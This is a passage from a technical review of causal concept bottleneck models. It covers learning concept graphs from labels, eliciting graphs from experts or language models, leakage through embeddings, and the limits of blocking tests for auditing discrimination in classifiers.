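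On a data set of simple shape images, running a discovery algorithm on the labels and learning the graph during training gave different graphs. In these images, an object's size depends on its shape and horizontal position. Shape and position are unrelated, so size is a collider and the direction of the arrows can be recovered from the labels. The discovery algorithm, GRaSP, recovered the correct direction, but the graph learned during training reversed the arrow between shape and size, predicting shape from size. On CIFAR-10, GRaSP required too much computation to run, but Causal CGM could still learn a graph.

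Dominici and colleagues suggest combining the routes by fixing the arrows that a discovery algorithm has directed and letting training determine the rest. Every arrow then has a direction, but the directions set by training are again the ones that suit prediction. A discovery algorithm can also describe a model. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) replaces the true labels in a text data set with a language model's predictions, so that the graph reflects the model.

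### A common cause without a column

PC and GES assume that the table has a column for every common cause of two concepts. Suppose a table contains bronchitis and lung cancer but not smoking, and that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer. Because smoking is more common among people with bronchitis, 7.0% of them have lung cancer, compared with 4.3% of people without bronchitis. No other column explains the difference, so with enough patients both algorithms put an edge between the two diseases. If the edge becomes an arrow from bronchitis to cancer, the graph implies that curing bronchitis would prevent cancer.

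Leaving out an intermediate concept does less harm. Without bronchitis, the chain becomes S → D, which is still correct because smoking does cause breathlessness. An omission does more harm when the missing concept affects two of the remaining concepts.

Automatic concept selection doesn't account for this distinction. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* drops concepts that rarely appear in the text or that fit every class. De Felice and colleagues drop machine-proposed concepts that closely resemble another concept or have no good match among the training images. These filters make sense for prediction, but a rare or invisible concept can still be the common cause of two visible ones. De Felice and colleagues leave hidden common causes to future work with graphs that can mark them. However, an edge that marks a hidden common cause doesn't specify which concept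 the network should compute first.

### Noisy and machine-made labels

Label errors can add edges as well as hide them. Suppose smoking and breathlessness are recorded correctly, but a random 10% of the bronchitis labels are wrong. Among patients labelled as having bronchitis, 75% of smokers and 66% of non-smokers are now breathless, where correct labels would give 80% for both. The rates differ because smokers with this label are more likely than non-smokers with it to actually have bronchitis. Smoking and breathlessness therefore remain dependent given the bronchitis label, so PC keeps a false edge between them. More data make this worse, because the same nine-point difference is stronger statistical evidence in a larger sample.

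Errors in machine-made labels are unlikely to be random. The model that labelled the chest x-rays scored how well each image matched each concept, and De Felice and colleagues split the scores for each concept into two clusters, "present" and "absent". This produces two groups even if almost no patient has the finding. Two concepts with similar names will also tend to get similar scores for the same image, so their errors are correlated and can create a false edge in the graph.

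Nobody has yet measured how much this matters for the models described here. Dominici and colleagues acknowledge that missing or noisy labels may worsen the graphs. Chen and Zhao's circuit requires a graph and complete labels. They suggest discovery algorithms and machine-made labels as substitutes, and leave a systematic study of them to future work.

### One set of labels for a whole species

Most work on the bird photographs uses labels that Koh and colleagues produced by majority vote. If annotators marked a concept as present in most photographs of a species, every photograph of that species gets the label. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels with the original ones for each photograph and found they agree in about 82% of cases. Counting only labels the annotators were sure of raises agreement only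 to about 84%. Some disagreements arise because a leg or tail is out of view, others because males and females of a species look different.

After the vote, the 11,788 photographs have only 200 distinct rows of concept labels, each repeated about 59 times, but the statistical tests used in causal discovery treat every copy as an independent observation. Suppose two concepts have a correlation of 0.1 across the species, which could easily be chance. With 200 rows, the chi-squared statistic is 200 × 0.1² = 2, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 11,788 rows, it is 118, so PC keeps the edge.

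Adding the species to the table as the label causes the opposite problem. All photographs of one species have the same concept values, so every pair of concepts passes the test for independence given the species. PC then removes all the edges between concepts.

The original labels avoid both problems but have others. A single annotator labelled each photograph, and Saralajew and colleagues show a picture of a bird's head whose annotator also described the body and tail. An annotator who fills in unseen parts from experience records which features usually go together, and an algorithm will find those connections even when the photographs don't show them.

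### Concepts that define one another

If some concepts determine another exactly, the no-cancellation assumption fails. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which X determines Y exactly. Once X is held fixed, Y cannot vary, so it appears independent of Z and PC removes the edge between them. PC also removes the edge between X and Z, because Y separates them, which leaves Z with no cause in the learned graph.

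The Asia network contains a concept of this kind, "either", which is true if the patient has lung cancer or tuberculosis. It affects whether the x-ray is abnormal, but its value is fixed once both diseases are known. This may explain some of PC's six errors on that network. GES has an advantage here because predicting an abnormal x-ray from "either" fits the data as well as predicting it from the two diseases, but needs two probabilities instead of four. *A Review and Roadmap of Deep Learning Causal Discovery* (2022) says more generally that score-based methods weaken the assumption by measuring fit instead of testing independence.

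GES cannot identify the graph when two concepts carry exactly the same information. In the four-variable data set of Dominici and colleagues, one concept is the opposite of another. If the labels follow this rule without exception, either concept could cause the other, and either could be the one that affects the label. Both versions of Causal CGM matched the intended graph, but the label table alone was not enough to identify it.

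Another difficult case is a concept that is true when exactly one of two others is true. For example, a person is winking if one eye is closed and the other is open. If each eye were closed half the time, independently of the other, knowing whether the left eye is closed would not help predict winking, and the same holds for the right eye. PC would therefore remove the edges between winking and each eye in its first round of tests, and GES would not add them because neither edge alone would improve its score. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) lists such relations and nearly indistinguishable variables among the violations of the assumption.

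Mutually exclusive concepts instead produce too many edges. If a data set has a separate yes-or-no concept for each tail colour, the colours all depend on each other, because a red tail rules out a blue one. Holding some of the colours fixed does not remove the dependence between the rest. A discovery algorithm with enough data will therefore connect every pair, but these edges add no causal information. Merging the colours into a single concept with several values before running the algorithm avoids this.

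Some methods detect deterministic relations or remove the variables involved. According to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), earlier methods of this kind recover only an equivalence class and do not allow for hidden common causes. For concepts a designer has defined by a rule, such as "camouflage" in the modified bird data, it is simpler to write the rule into the graph and run discovery only on the other concepts.

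### Photographs that never enter the collection

The way photographs are selected for a dataset can also create edges. Suppose smiling and heavy makeup are unrelated, each occurs in half of all photographs, and an agency publishes only photographs with at least one of the two. In the published photographs, half the people with heavy makeup smile, while everyone without it smiles because the agency discarded photographs with neither. An algorithm given only the published photographs will connect smiling and makeup, although neither affects the other and no third concept causes both.

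Hospital data have the same weakness, because doctors order x-rays for patients who have a symptom or a risk factor. The data include only these selected patients, so the algorithm cannot compare them with those left out. Collecting more cases in the same way strengthens the evidence for the false edge. A team that knows the selection rule could model it, or check the edge against data collected differently.

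## Taking the graph from experts or language models

The labels alone don't determine the direction of either edge in the chain S → B → D, but any doctor knows that smoking (S) causes bronchitis (B) and not the other way round. Given that the first arrow runs from S to B, the second must run from B to D, because an arrow from D to B would create a collider, which the tests have already ruled out. A team can get such knowledge from experts or a language model.

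### Causes or permitted steps

A team can ask an expert which concepts cause others in the world, or which concepts a person may use to infer others. Chen and Zhao need the causal relations because their circuit computes do-interventions, while CREAM needs only the inferential ones. Kalampalikis and colleagues point every arrow between a concept and a label towards the label, arguing that experts reason "downwards" to their answer.

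Their clothing graph, a hierarchy they adapted from earlier work on classifying fashion images, shows the difference. Being clothing does not cause a garment to be a top, but each step narrows the possibilities, and a user can check the steps one by one.

Whoever draws the graph also chooses the concepts. The eight categories in the clothing hierarchy cannot separate a T-shirt from a pullover, or a sandal from a sneaker. Even a model that predicted all eight correctly could use them to identify at most 60% of items. Kalampalikis and colleagues therefore added summer, winter and mild seasons as concepts, which raised this limit to 100%.

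An expert who knows only some of the relations can still use CREAM. She specifies the relations she knows and leaves the other concepts connected in both directions. The network can use any of these unspecified connections, so only the connections she removed restrict its reasoning.

### When the label causes the concepts

A bird's species determines its plumage, but a birdwatcher reasons in the opposite direction, from plumage to species. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of two species, A and B. In species A, 90% of birds have a red crown and, independently, 90% have a red tail. In species B, both figures are 10%. The causal graph has arrows from species to crown and from species to tail.

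Suppose the photograph is uninformative and a user corrects "red crown" to true. The result depends on the graph and the update rule:

| | P(red tail) | P(species A) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Causal graph, recompute descendants | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Graph with species last, recompute descendants | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Either graph, condition on the crown | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Recomputing descendants along the true causal graph after changing the crown would not update the tail or species, because dyeing a bird's crown would change neither. The third row uses a graph with arrows from crown to tail and from both to species. This graph gives the right answer to the user's question, even though it is false as a description of birds.

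The arrow from crown to tail is necessary in that graph. If the expert draws only the arrows into species, the network treats crown and tail as unrelated. Correcting the crown then leaves the tail at 0.50 and gives species A a probability of 0.74 instead of 0.90. Reversing the arrows of a simple causal graph can therefore require extra arrows, which an expert who thinks only about the label may miss.

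Chen and Zhao assume that no concept is an effect of the label, which they call natural for concept bottlenecks. The assumption matches how the network computes, but if the arrows represent causes, it excludes species recognition and much of medical diagnosis, where concepts are effects of the label. Chen and Zhao avoid this problem in their image experiments because they define the label from the concepts, as the sum of two digits or a combination of five facial attributes.

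De Felice and colleagues face the same difficulty, since C2BM discards every concept that is not an ancestor of the label. If the label were species and the causal graph were correct, C2BM would discard plumage. In their bird experiment, the label is instead "survival", which they calculate from camouflage, flight adaptation and hunting ability.

Their procedure for chest x-rays is harder to reconcile with this rule. They ask GPT-4o for the features most important for recognising a collapsed lung, variables associated with its presence or absence, and broader categories it belongs to, without asking specifically for causes. Features that help a doctor recognise a disease are often its effects, so a correct causal graph would put them downstream of the label, where C2BM ignores them.

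Sometimes an arrow's direction depends on what the label means. Arthritis narrows the gap between the bones of the knee, so an arrow from the gap to the disease would be wrong. But if the label is the grade a radiologist assigns after looking at the gap, the gap does influence the label. The same applies to CREAM's face graph, which has arrows from an open mouth and high cheekbones to "smiling". A smile opens the mouth and lifts the cheeks, but an annotator labels someone as smiling by looking at the mouth and cheeks. Kalampalikis and colleagues note that a reasoning graph can mirror the structure experts use when they annotate data.

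### How far experts agree

The experiments with these models offer little evidence on whether two experts would draw the same graph. Chen and Zhao drew the graph for their five facial attributes themselves, and Kalampalikis and colleagues based their bird graph on the assumption that attributes of the same type, such as colours or patterns, are related. Neither paper compares graphs drawn independently by several people.

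The face data show how much a graph can depend on the question asked. CREAM predicts smiling from an open mouth. C2BM has "mouth slightly open" as its label and "smiling" among its candidate concepts, so any arrow it uses between the two must run from smiling to the open mouth. Both graphs can be right if one describes how to recognise a smile and the other describes what a smile does to a face. A study of agreement between experts would have to ask every expert exactly the same question.

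A comparison of experts' graphs would also need a suitable measure of agreement, because most pairs of concepts have no arrow between them. Suppose two doctors each draw eight arrows among the eight variables of the chest clinic and share only four. They agree about 20 of the 28 pairs, or 71%, even though each rejects half of the other's arrows. The 112 bird concepts form 6,216 pairs, more than anyone is likely to consider one by one.

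Predictive accuracy is a poor way to settle such disagreements. When Kalampalikis and colleagues replaced their hand-drawn face graph with one that Causal CGM had discovered, CREAM's accuracy on smiling went from 80.9% to 79.6%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points between runs. Its accuracy on the concepts hardly changed.

### Asking a language model about the undirected edges

De Felice and colleagues let GES find the edges and use a language model to complete the graph. For each edge that GES leaves undirected, the procedure has four steps:

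1. The language model writes short search queries from a question such as whether smoking influences lung cancer. The system retrieves ten web pages and ten abstracts of scientific papers. For proteins, faces and coloured digits, the researchers supplied documents of their own.
2. The system cuts the documents into overlapping passages and selects the five closest in meaning to a rephrased version of the question.
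3. The language model receives the passages with the names and descriptions of the two concepts. It chooses one of three answers: changing the first concept changes the second, changing the second changes the first, or neither affects the other.
4. The system repeats the query ten times and adopts the most frequent answer. It directs the edge accordingly, or deletes it if the answer is "neither".

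Asking a language model the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer reduces random variation but reinforces a consistent mistake. Suppose there are only two possible answers and each query is independent. If the model is right 70% of the time, more than half of ten queries return the right answer in 85% of cases, but this falls to 17% if the model is right 40% of the time.

Because the model evaluates each edge separately, its answers can also conflict with the data. They might imply that smoking and breathlessness both cause bronchitis, which would create the collider that GES had excluded. A doctor could make the same mistake, but the conflict would show that one of the answers should be rechecked.

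The third answer, "neither", applies both when two concepts have no causal connection and when they share a cause that is missing from the table. If the table lacks smoking, "neither" is the right answer for bronchitis and lung cancer, and the system deletes the edge between them. The graph then correctly implies that curing one disease would not prevent the other. But confirming bronchitis no longer raises the predicted probability of lung cancer, although it should.

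### Errors with and without the language model

The table compares the number of wrong edges on the five published networks. The column "No edges" gives the errors of a graph that leaves every pair unconnected. In the two columns for the language model alone, the model judges every pair of variables without GES.

| Network | No edges | Language model alone | Language model with documents | GES | GES, then language model with documents |
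|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 13 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs | 17 | 20 | 12 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 351 | 226 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm | 46 | 543 | – | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 107 | – | 22 | 22 |

After GES, the language model removed 16 errors across the five networks, ten of them on Sachs. On Asia, the remaining error is the missing arrow from "been in Asia" to tuberculosis. The model could not add it because it received only the edges that GES had found and left undirected.

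For the same reason, the language model's review cannot repair a poor starting graph. When De Felice and colleagues used PC instead of GES on Asia, the graph had six errors both before and after the review. On Sachs, the full procedure made 15 errors with 100 cases and seven with 5,000, so the model's background knowledge did not make up for edges missed in the smaller table.

On Hailfinder, De Felice and colleagues repeated the review with three language models and four prompt styles, and all twelve combinations gave exactly the same average number of errors. The most likely explanation is that GES had already directed almost every edge, rightly or wrongly, so the language models had few or no edges left to direct.

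On Sachs, GES found all 17 true edges but directed none of them. After the language model's review, the graph had seven errors with a combined penalty of 1.83. Every edge had been either directed or deleted, so this total is possible only if the model directed ten edges correctly, reversed one and deleted six. Those six were real causal links, and corrections can no longer travel along them.

### Why asking about every pair fails

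A graph with no edges would have had fewer errors than the language model's graph alone on every network. This is partly because the question put to the model also picks up indirect effects. In the chain, changing whether people smoke changes how many are breathless, so a model that answers correctly adds an arrow from S to D. The true graph has no such arrow because the effect passes through bronchitis.

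In the full chest-clinic network, eight pairs of variables are linked directly and another ten only through other variables. A language model that knew perfectly which variables affect which would therefore add ten false arrows. The actual model made 13 errors, with a total penalty of 13. Only a false arrow carries a penalty of 1, so all 13 errors were false arrows and the model must have got all eight true arrows right. Starting with GES avoids most of this problem, because GES has already dropped many of the indirect links.

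The figure of 351 for Insurance needs more caution. The network has 27 variables and therefore 351 pairs, so the model would have had to connect all 299 unconnected pairs and get all 52 true arrows wrong. Its total penalty of 336 is also higher than 316, the most that the stated penalties allow for this network. An error in processing or scoring the answers seems more likely than the model getting every pair wrong.

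With retrieved documents, the model made 226 errors on Insurance, which is about as good as guessing. Someone who guessed evenly among the three answers would be wrong on two-thirds of the pairs, or 234, although De Felice and colleagues list 117 as the average for a random classifier. They left out Alarm and Hailfinder because checking every pair with documents took more than 24 hours.

### Newer models, better prompts and retrieved documents

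The choice of language model mattered most on Sachs, where the variables are proteins and other molecules that carry signals in cells. De Felice and colleagues tried four prompts: the question alone, the question with an explanation of what counts as causal, the same explanation with examples, and a request to reason step by step. The table gives the average number of errors on Sachs over three runs.

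| | Bare question | Explanation | Explanation and examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

GPT-5 did better with a bare question than either older model did with any prompt. Its three errors in the last column had an average total penalty of 0.92, which is consistent with two reversed arrows and one missing arrow. The older models' penalties are consistent with about six or seven missing arrows. So most of GPT-5's advantage seems to come from recognising that a causal link exists, rather than from choosing its direction.

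The differences are much smaller on the other networks, since a better language model helps only where GES leaves part of the graph undecided. With step-by-step prompts on Insurance, GPT-5 made 19.5 errors, GPT-4o 21.0 and GPT-4o-mini 21.5. On Alarm, every combination of model and prompt averaged between 9 and 11 errors. On Asia, all of them made one error, presumably the arrow that GES had missed.

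The effect of the documents was just as uneven. De Felice and colleagues had GPT-4o review the edges from GES on two networks, with and without the documents. On the Sachs network, the documents reduced the errors from 12 to 7. The penalties suggest that GPT-4o deleted 11 of the 17 true links without the documents and 6 with them. On Alarm, it made 10 errors either way.

### Benchmarks with published answers

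A widely used software repository distributes all five networks, the newest of which dates from 2005. A language model may therefore have learned the graphs themselves during training, as well as the medicine or meteorology behind them. A good score on these networks does not show how the model would perform on a graph nobody has drawn before.

The problem is more direct for Sachs, a network from a 2005 paper on protein signalling. The documents that De Felice and colleagues supplied included this paper, which is also the source of the answers used to score the language model. The drop from 12 errors to seven may therefore measure how well GPT-4o finds a published result, which is useful but different from working out a causal graph from general knowledge. De Felice and colleagues suggest that retrieval helped because the model had seen too little about proteins in training. They compared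 reviews of the GES edges with and without documents on only one other network, Alarm, where the documents made no difference.

Simple recall doesn't explain all the results. A model that could reproduce the published Asia graph would not have added 13 false arrows when asked about every pair of variables. The tested model could have memorized the true arrows and also answered "yes" for indirect effects, but the scores don't show whether it did this or used medical knowledge. The reason for GPT-5's lead on Sachs is also unclear, since a newer model may have more biological knowledge, have memorized the network better, or use the supplied paper more accurately.

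Several changes to the test would help separate these explanations. Researchers could withhold the source paper while keeping other documents about the same proteins, or use a causal graph that experiments established only after the model's training ended. They could also supply a document with one arrow reversed. The model is reading the document if it gives the reversed direction, and relying on what it learned in training if it still gives the published one.

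Kalampalikis and colleagues suggest that teams without an expert could use language models either to refine discovered graphs or to infer relations directly from text. These experiments support the first use better. But De Felice and colleagues warn that their procedure needs sound background knowledge and carefully written prompts, and that biases in the documents or the data can make the graph less reliable.

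### Deleting the link between colour and parity

The coloured digits are the clearest example of a language model removing a false link. In the training images, all odd digits were green and all even digits were red or blue, so colour predicted parity as reliably as the number did.

GES connects colour with parity because its score penalises larger graphs. Three chains fit the labels equally well and differ only in which concept is in the middle. The graph needs 23 probabilities with parity in the middle, 32 with colour and 39 with the number, so number – parity – colour scores best. This chain has no collider, so both edges stay undirected and go to the language model for review.

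The language model deleted the edge between colour and parity, leaving the number as the only concept that determines parity. The correlation had no exceptions in the training images, so more images of the same kind could not have led GES to this graph without knowledge from outside the data.

On the test images, which reversed the colours, correcting the colour did not improve parity prediction in any model that De Felice and colleagues compared. Correcting the number brought C2BM to the accuracy of about 90% mentioned earlier.

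This example involves only one edge, and the decision to remove it took only common knowledge. The same method is risky on an unfamiliar subject. In the protein network, GPT-4o deleted six real links after classifying the variables in each pair as having no effect on each other. A reviewer who sees only that an edge was removed cannot tell whether it was a shortcut or a real cause.

The remaining errors on the digits have a different cause. A number determines its own parity, yet C2BM still got parity wrong on about one image in ten after a person had entered the right number. These errors must come from the weights that C2BM applies to the number. A hypernetwork computes those weights from the image, where the colour is still visible.

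## Whether the graph describes what the model does

De Felice and colleagues also ran C2BM with graphs they had deliberately corrupted. In one test on the five published networks, they randomly reversed, removed or added a percentage of the edges. In another, they gradually flattened the graph by connecting a growing percentage of concepts directly to the label and removing those concepts' other outgoing edges. The table shows how often the resulting models predicted the label correctly.

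| Accuracy (%) | 5% of edges altered | 100% of edges altered | 5% of concepts flattened | 100% of concepts flattened | Opaque network, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 71.8 | 70.2 | 72.0 | 71.1 | 71.0 |
| Sachs | 65.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 64.9 | 65.8 |
| Insurance | 67.2 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Alarm | 61.9 | 61.4 | 62.6 | 61.3 | 62.8 |
| Hailfinder | 74.0 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 72.9 | 72.0 |

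The largest fall is 2.7 points, on Insurance, where the margin of error is about three points. De Felice and colleagues conclude that C2BM is robust to errors in the graph.

If label accuracy is the same whether the graph is good or bad, someone who needs only the label can use a poor graph, but accuracy can't be used to detect one. "Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models" reports that C2BM predicts the label about as well with the learned graph as with the true one (66.4% with either on Insurance), and counts this as evidence that the learned graph is good. That argument is weak, because C2BM would have predicted the label about as well with a bad graph.

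The corruption test also measured only the label, and only before any concept was corrected. In the earlier example, C2BM gives the patient with thickened airway walls a probability of 0.8 for smoking, 0.86 for bronchitis and 0.70 for breathlessness. Suppose a corrupted graph replaces the arrow from bronchitis to breathlessness with one from smoking to breathlessness. The hypernetwork can set the weights for smoking and not smoking both to 0.70, which keeps the prediction for breathlessness at 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.70. If a doctor then finds that the patient doesn't have bronchitis and corrects that concept, the probability of breathlessness falls to 0.10 with the original graph but stays at 0.70 with the corrupted one. The two models have the same accuracy until someone corrects a concept, so repeating the test with corrections would be far more informative.

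### A proof that cancels the parents

De Felice and colleagues present the corruption test as support for their theorem that C2BM can approximate any function whatever its graph. Their proof goes through the graph from the top:

1. A root has no parents. A neural network predicts it from its embedding, and such a network can approximate any function of the image.
2. A node with one parent, itself a root, is the parent's value times a weight: V_i = θ(x) · V_j. The weight comes from a neural network, so it too can be any function of the image.
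3. If a node has several parents, the hypernetwork can set all the weights but one to zero, which brings back the case of a single parent.
4. The same reasoning applies to each lower level in turn.

The difficulty is in step 2, where the weight must equal the node's target value divided by the parent's value. The proof represents concepts by logits, and a logit is zero when the probability is 0.5. For a target of 2, the weight must be 20 if the parent's logit is 0.1 and 200 if it is 0.01. If the logit is exactly zero, no weight works. With logits, this may affect only a few images. The problem is worse with true-or-false values, an extension De Felice and colleagues call trivial, because a false concept has the value zero. A node whose only parent was "smoker" would then get the same value for every non-smoker, whatever the x-ray showed.

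Another part of the paper supplies a repair. In the equations for classification, a parent enters with one probability for each of its states, as smoking did in the earlier example. P(S) and P(not S) add up to 1 and can never both be zero. If the hypernetwork gives both the weight t, the result is

t · P(S) + t · P(not S) = t

The theorem then holds for any value of the parent, but only because the parent cancels out. Step 3 has already given the other parents a weight of zero, so a network built as in the proof would use none of the arrows in its graph.

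A trained C2BM doesn't have to behave like this. Its predictions for intermediate concepts improved after corrections further up the graph, which would be impossible if every parent's influence cancelled out. Training also discourages it, because true values randomly replace some of the predictions, and the hypernetwork computes its weights without access to those values. Different weights for smokers and non-smokers therefore give better predictions when an x-ray gives little information about bronchitis, but equal weights do just as well when the x-ray shows bronchitis clearly. An arrow's influence can therefore vary from one image to the next, although the graph stays the same.

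### Accuracy with most of the concepts gone

Another experiment shows more clearly how much information can bypass the concepts. De Felice and colleagues removed most of the concepts. On Asia they kept only smoking and the label, breathlessness. Of Alarm's 37 variables, they kept six concepts and the label.

| Accuracy (%) | Asia, all concepts | Asia, smoking only | Alarm, all concepts | Alarm, six concepts |
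|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 71.0 | 71.0 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| CBM, linear predictor | 71.2 | 56.0 | 62.7 | 52.7 |
| CBM, non-linear predictor | 71.2 | 58.6 | 62.3 | 52.8 |
| Stochastic CBM | 70.7 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 53.5 |
| CEM | 71.1 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 61.8 |
| C2BM | 71.4 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 60.5 |

The CEM and C2BM, which use embeddings, lose almost no accuracy, while the other concept models lose around ten points or more. In the chain S → B → D, someone who knew only whether each patient smoked would predict breathlessness correctly 60.5% of the time. The figure should be similar for the full clinic, which has a few more diseases. So about ten points of C2BM's 70.8% accuracy must come from other information that reaches the label through the embedding.

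This is legitimate in a structural causal model, because bronchitis becomes part of the exogenous variable U_D once it is no longer in the graph. But even when bronchitis has its own node, C2BM's training doesn't keep information about bronchitis out of the embedding for breathlessness. Evidence of bronchitis can then reach breathlessness both along the arrow and directly from the image. An embedding can even override a parent, as in the errors C2BM still made on the coloured digits after corrections to the number.

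Structural causal models usually treat the exogenous variables as independent of one another, but in these networks they all come from the same image. Dominici and colleagues' formal definition of Causal CGM includes an arrow from the input to every exogenous variable, which makes the image a common cause of all the concepts. The concept graph shown to a user omits that common cause.

### Leakage and side channels

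Leakage is information about the input that reaches the answer through the concept layer without being part of any concept's stated meaning. It can occur even when each concept is a single number. Suppose a network gives "smoker" a probability of 0.95 for smokers whose x-rays show bronchitis and 0.65 for other smokers. Both values count as correct predictions of smoking, but the next layer can use the difference to predict breathlessness. If a doctor confirms that a patient smokes, the value is set to 1 and the next layer loses the information about bronchitis. The correction can then make the prediction of breathlessness worse, an effect that Kalampalikis and colleagues cite as a sign of leakage.

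They define the amount of leakage as the accuracy a model gains over the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − accuracy of the best predictor from true concepts, 0)

For C2BM with smoking alone, Λ would be about 70.8 − 60.5 ≈ 10 points. However, Kalampalikis and colleagues make an exception for models with a side channel, a path meant to carry information that the concepts lack. They say that C2BM and Causal CGM both rely on one, but that neither accounts for how much it contributes to the prediction. Whether those ten points are leakage therefore depends on whether a user knows about the channel. Λ also misses any leakage that doesn't raise accuracy above the limit. A model with a complete set of concepts could take half its evidence from the embeddings and still have a Λ of zero.

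CREAM keeps its side channel separate from the concepts' embeddings. Kalampalikis and colleagues regularise the channel during training so that predictions depend mainly on the concepts, and they propose a measure of how much the predictions rely on the channel. A designer can also leave the channel out, so that two images with the same values for the concepts that feed the label always get the same prediction. This isn't possible in C2BM, because its embeddings supply the weights of its equations and so can't be removed.

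Even without its side channel, CREAM can leak information through concept probabilities such as 0.95 and 0.65. Kalampalikis and colleagues expect less leakage than in a flat CBM because the masks stop a label from using irrelevant concepts, and they report that their experiments support this. However, the masks do not limit what information the value of a permitted concept can carry.

### What blocking guarantees

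Dominici and colleagues propose two ways to verify that one concept does not influence another. An auditor can check that the graph has no path between them. If there is a path, she can block it by setting every child of the first concept to a constant, then change the first concept and check whether the second still changes.

The blocking test divides the effect that remains after blocking by the original effect. For Causal CGM, the result was zero on all four data sets, with no variation between runs. On faces, the flat CBM kept 98% of the effect, and in the CEM the effect grew to 106%. Causal CGM's zero follows from its design, because once all the children of a concept are constants, the concept's value no longer appears in any equation. The result therefore confirms that the code works as intended, but it does not depend on what the network has learned. In a flat bottleneck, a concept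 feeds the label directly, so there are no intermediate variables to set.

In the hiring example, "should be hired" requires both "qualified" and a pointy nose. Fixing "qualified" reduced the effect of attractiveness to zero in C2BM, for the same reason. In the other models the effect remained. It fell from 30.9% to 14.8% in the stochastic CBM and only from 12.5% to 11.8% in the CBM with a non-linear predictor.

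In these tests the image stays the same while the value of "attractive" changes. But an image of a face also shows whether the person is attractive, and C2BM computes the weights for "should be hired" from that image. Suppose two applicants both have pointy noses and an auditor sets "qualified" to true for both. The numbers are invented:

| | Weight on "qualified" | Score with "attractive" set to 1 | Score with "attractive" set to 0 |
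|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive applicant | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Unattractive applicant | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Changing the value of "attractive" has no effect on either applicant's score, so the result of the blocking test is a perfect zero. The attractive applicant still scores 0.3 higher, although both applicants have the same values for "qualified" and "pointy nose".

Training could lead C2BM to learn such weights. If it always received the true value of "qualified", attractiveness would add nothing, because "qualified" and a pointy nose determine the label. But most of the values it receives in training are its own predictions, which are sometimes wrong. Signs of attractiveness in the image help make up for those errors. The published results do not show whether the trained model uses these signs.

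Causal CGM can also pass on image information that a concept's label doesn't capture. Setting "qualified" to true selects that concept's "present" vector, which the model computes from the image. If the vector is (2, 1) for an attractive face and (2, 0) for an unattractive one, the next node's output can differ between them, even though "qualified" is true for both. Checking that the graph has no path between two concepts doesn't rule out such leaks, because the model still computes each concept's embedding from the whole image.

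The blocking guarantee establishes that the model makes no further use of the value it has assigned to "attractive", but that is not enough for an auditor to rule out discrimination by looks.

### Changing the node or changing the image

Both groups measure the influence of a concept by the causal concept effect, which Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2019. In its original form, the change happens in the image. As *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* describes it, a learned generator produces counterfactual inputs with the concept switched on or off, and the effect is the average change in the classifier's output. With A for "attractive", the two versions are:

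Effect of the image = average of f(x with A = 1) − f(x with A = 0)

Effect of the node = average of f(x, do(A = 1)) − f(x, do(A = 0))

The first formula applies f to two different pictures of a face, while the second applies it to one picture with two different values for a node. For the applicants in the example, the node has no effect after blocking, but the image would have an effect of 0.3 if the generator could turn one face into the other while changing only attractiveness.

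The image version is the right one for an auditor who wants to know how the system treats people who look different, and it includes everything the embeddings carry. But it depends on the generator. If the generator also adds lipstick when it makes a face more attractive, the measured effect includes the effect of lipstick.

An auditor could run a simpler test without a generator by setting "qualified" and "pointy nose" to true for every test photograph and comparing the average scores of attractive and unattractive people. All the parents of the label would then have the same values, so any difference in scores would have to come through the embeddings. A difference would show that information gets past the block, but it would not prove which attribute is responsible, because it might reflect something that goes along with attractiveness, such as age.

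A flat CBM that uses plain numbers doesn't need such a test for its label, because once a user has fixed all its concepts, the label is the same for every image. However, it cannot let attractiveness vary without affecting the label, because a direct arrow runs from attractiveness to the label.

### Fitting a graph to a finished network

DiConStruct (Moreira et al., 2024) trains a second model to reproduce an opaque network's predictions using concepts and a causal graph. The graph then serves as an explanation of the original network. Because the original network is unchanged, a team can use this approach on a system already in service without reducing its accuracy.

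Dominici and colleagues object that a model can match a network's outputs without working the same way. De Felice and colleagues add that DiConStruct may not even match the outputs. They also point out that it learns its graph from observational data alone, so the structure remains underdetermined.

Suppose the opaque network's predictions for breathlessness follow the probabilities of the chain from smoking to bronchitis to breathlessness. A second model could reproduce them with S → B → D or with S ← B → D, since both graphs imply the same joint probabilities. Setting smoking to true changes the prediction for breathlessness in the first graph but not in the second. The observed predictions can't distinguish the two graphs, and the opaque network has no node for smoking that someone could set, so deciding between them would take altered images.

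Dominici and colleagues say that models that are interpretable by design do not have this problem. That is true of the arrows, because the value of bronchitis in Causal CGM or C2BM enters the equation for breathlessness, but the vectors and weights computed from the image remain opaque.

### Measuring each concept's effect

*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* presents CCW-Net (Causal Concept Wrapper Network), which, unlike a causal graph, has no arrows between concepts. It converts the last hidden layer of a frozen pretrained network into one vector per concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, represents whether the concept is present, and its direction represents how the concept appears in a given case. An attention layer then combines the vectors in a sum to produce an output, so a concept whose vector is zero adds nothing.

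Four additional losses shape the effect of each concept during training:

- **Necessity:** switching on an absent concept should not change the output. A separate generative model supplies the vector the concept would have had.
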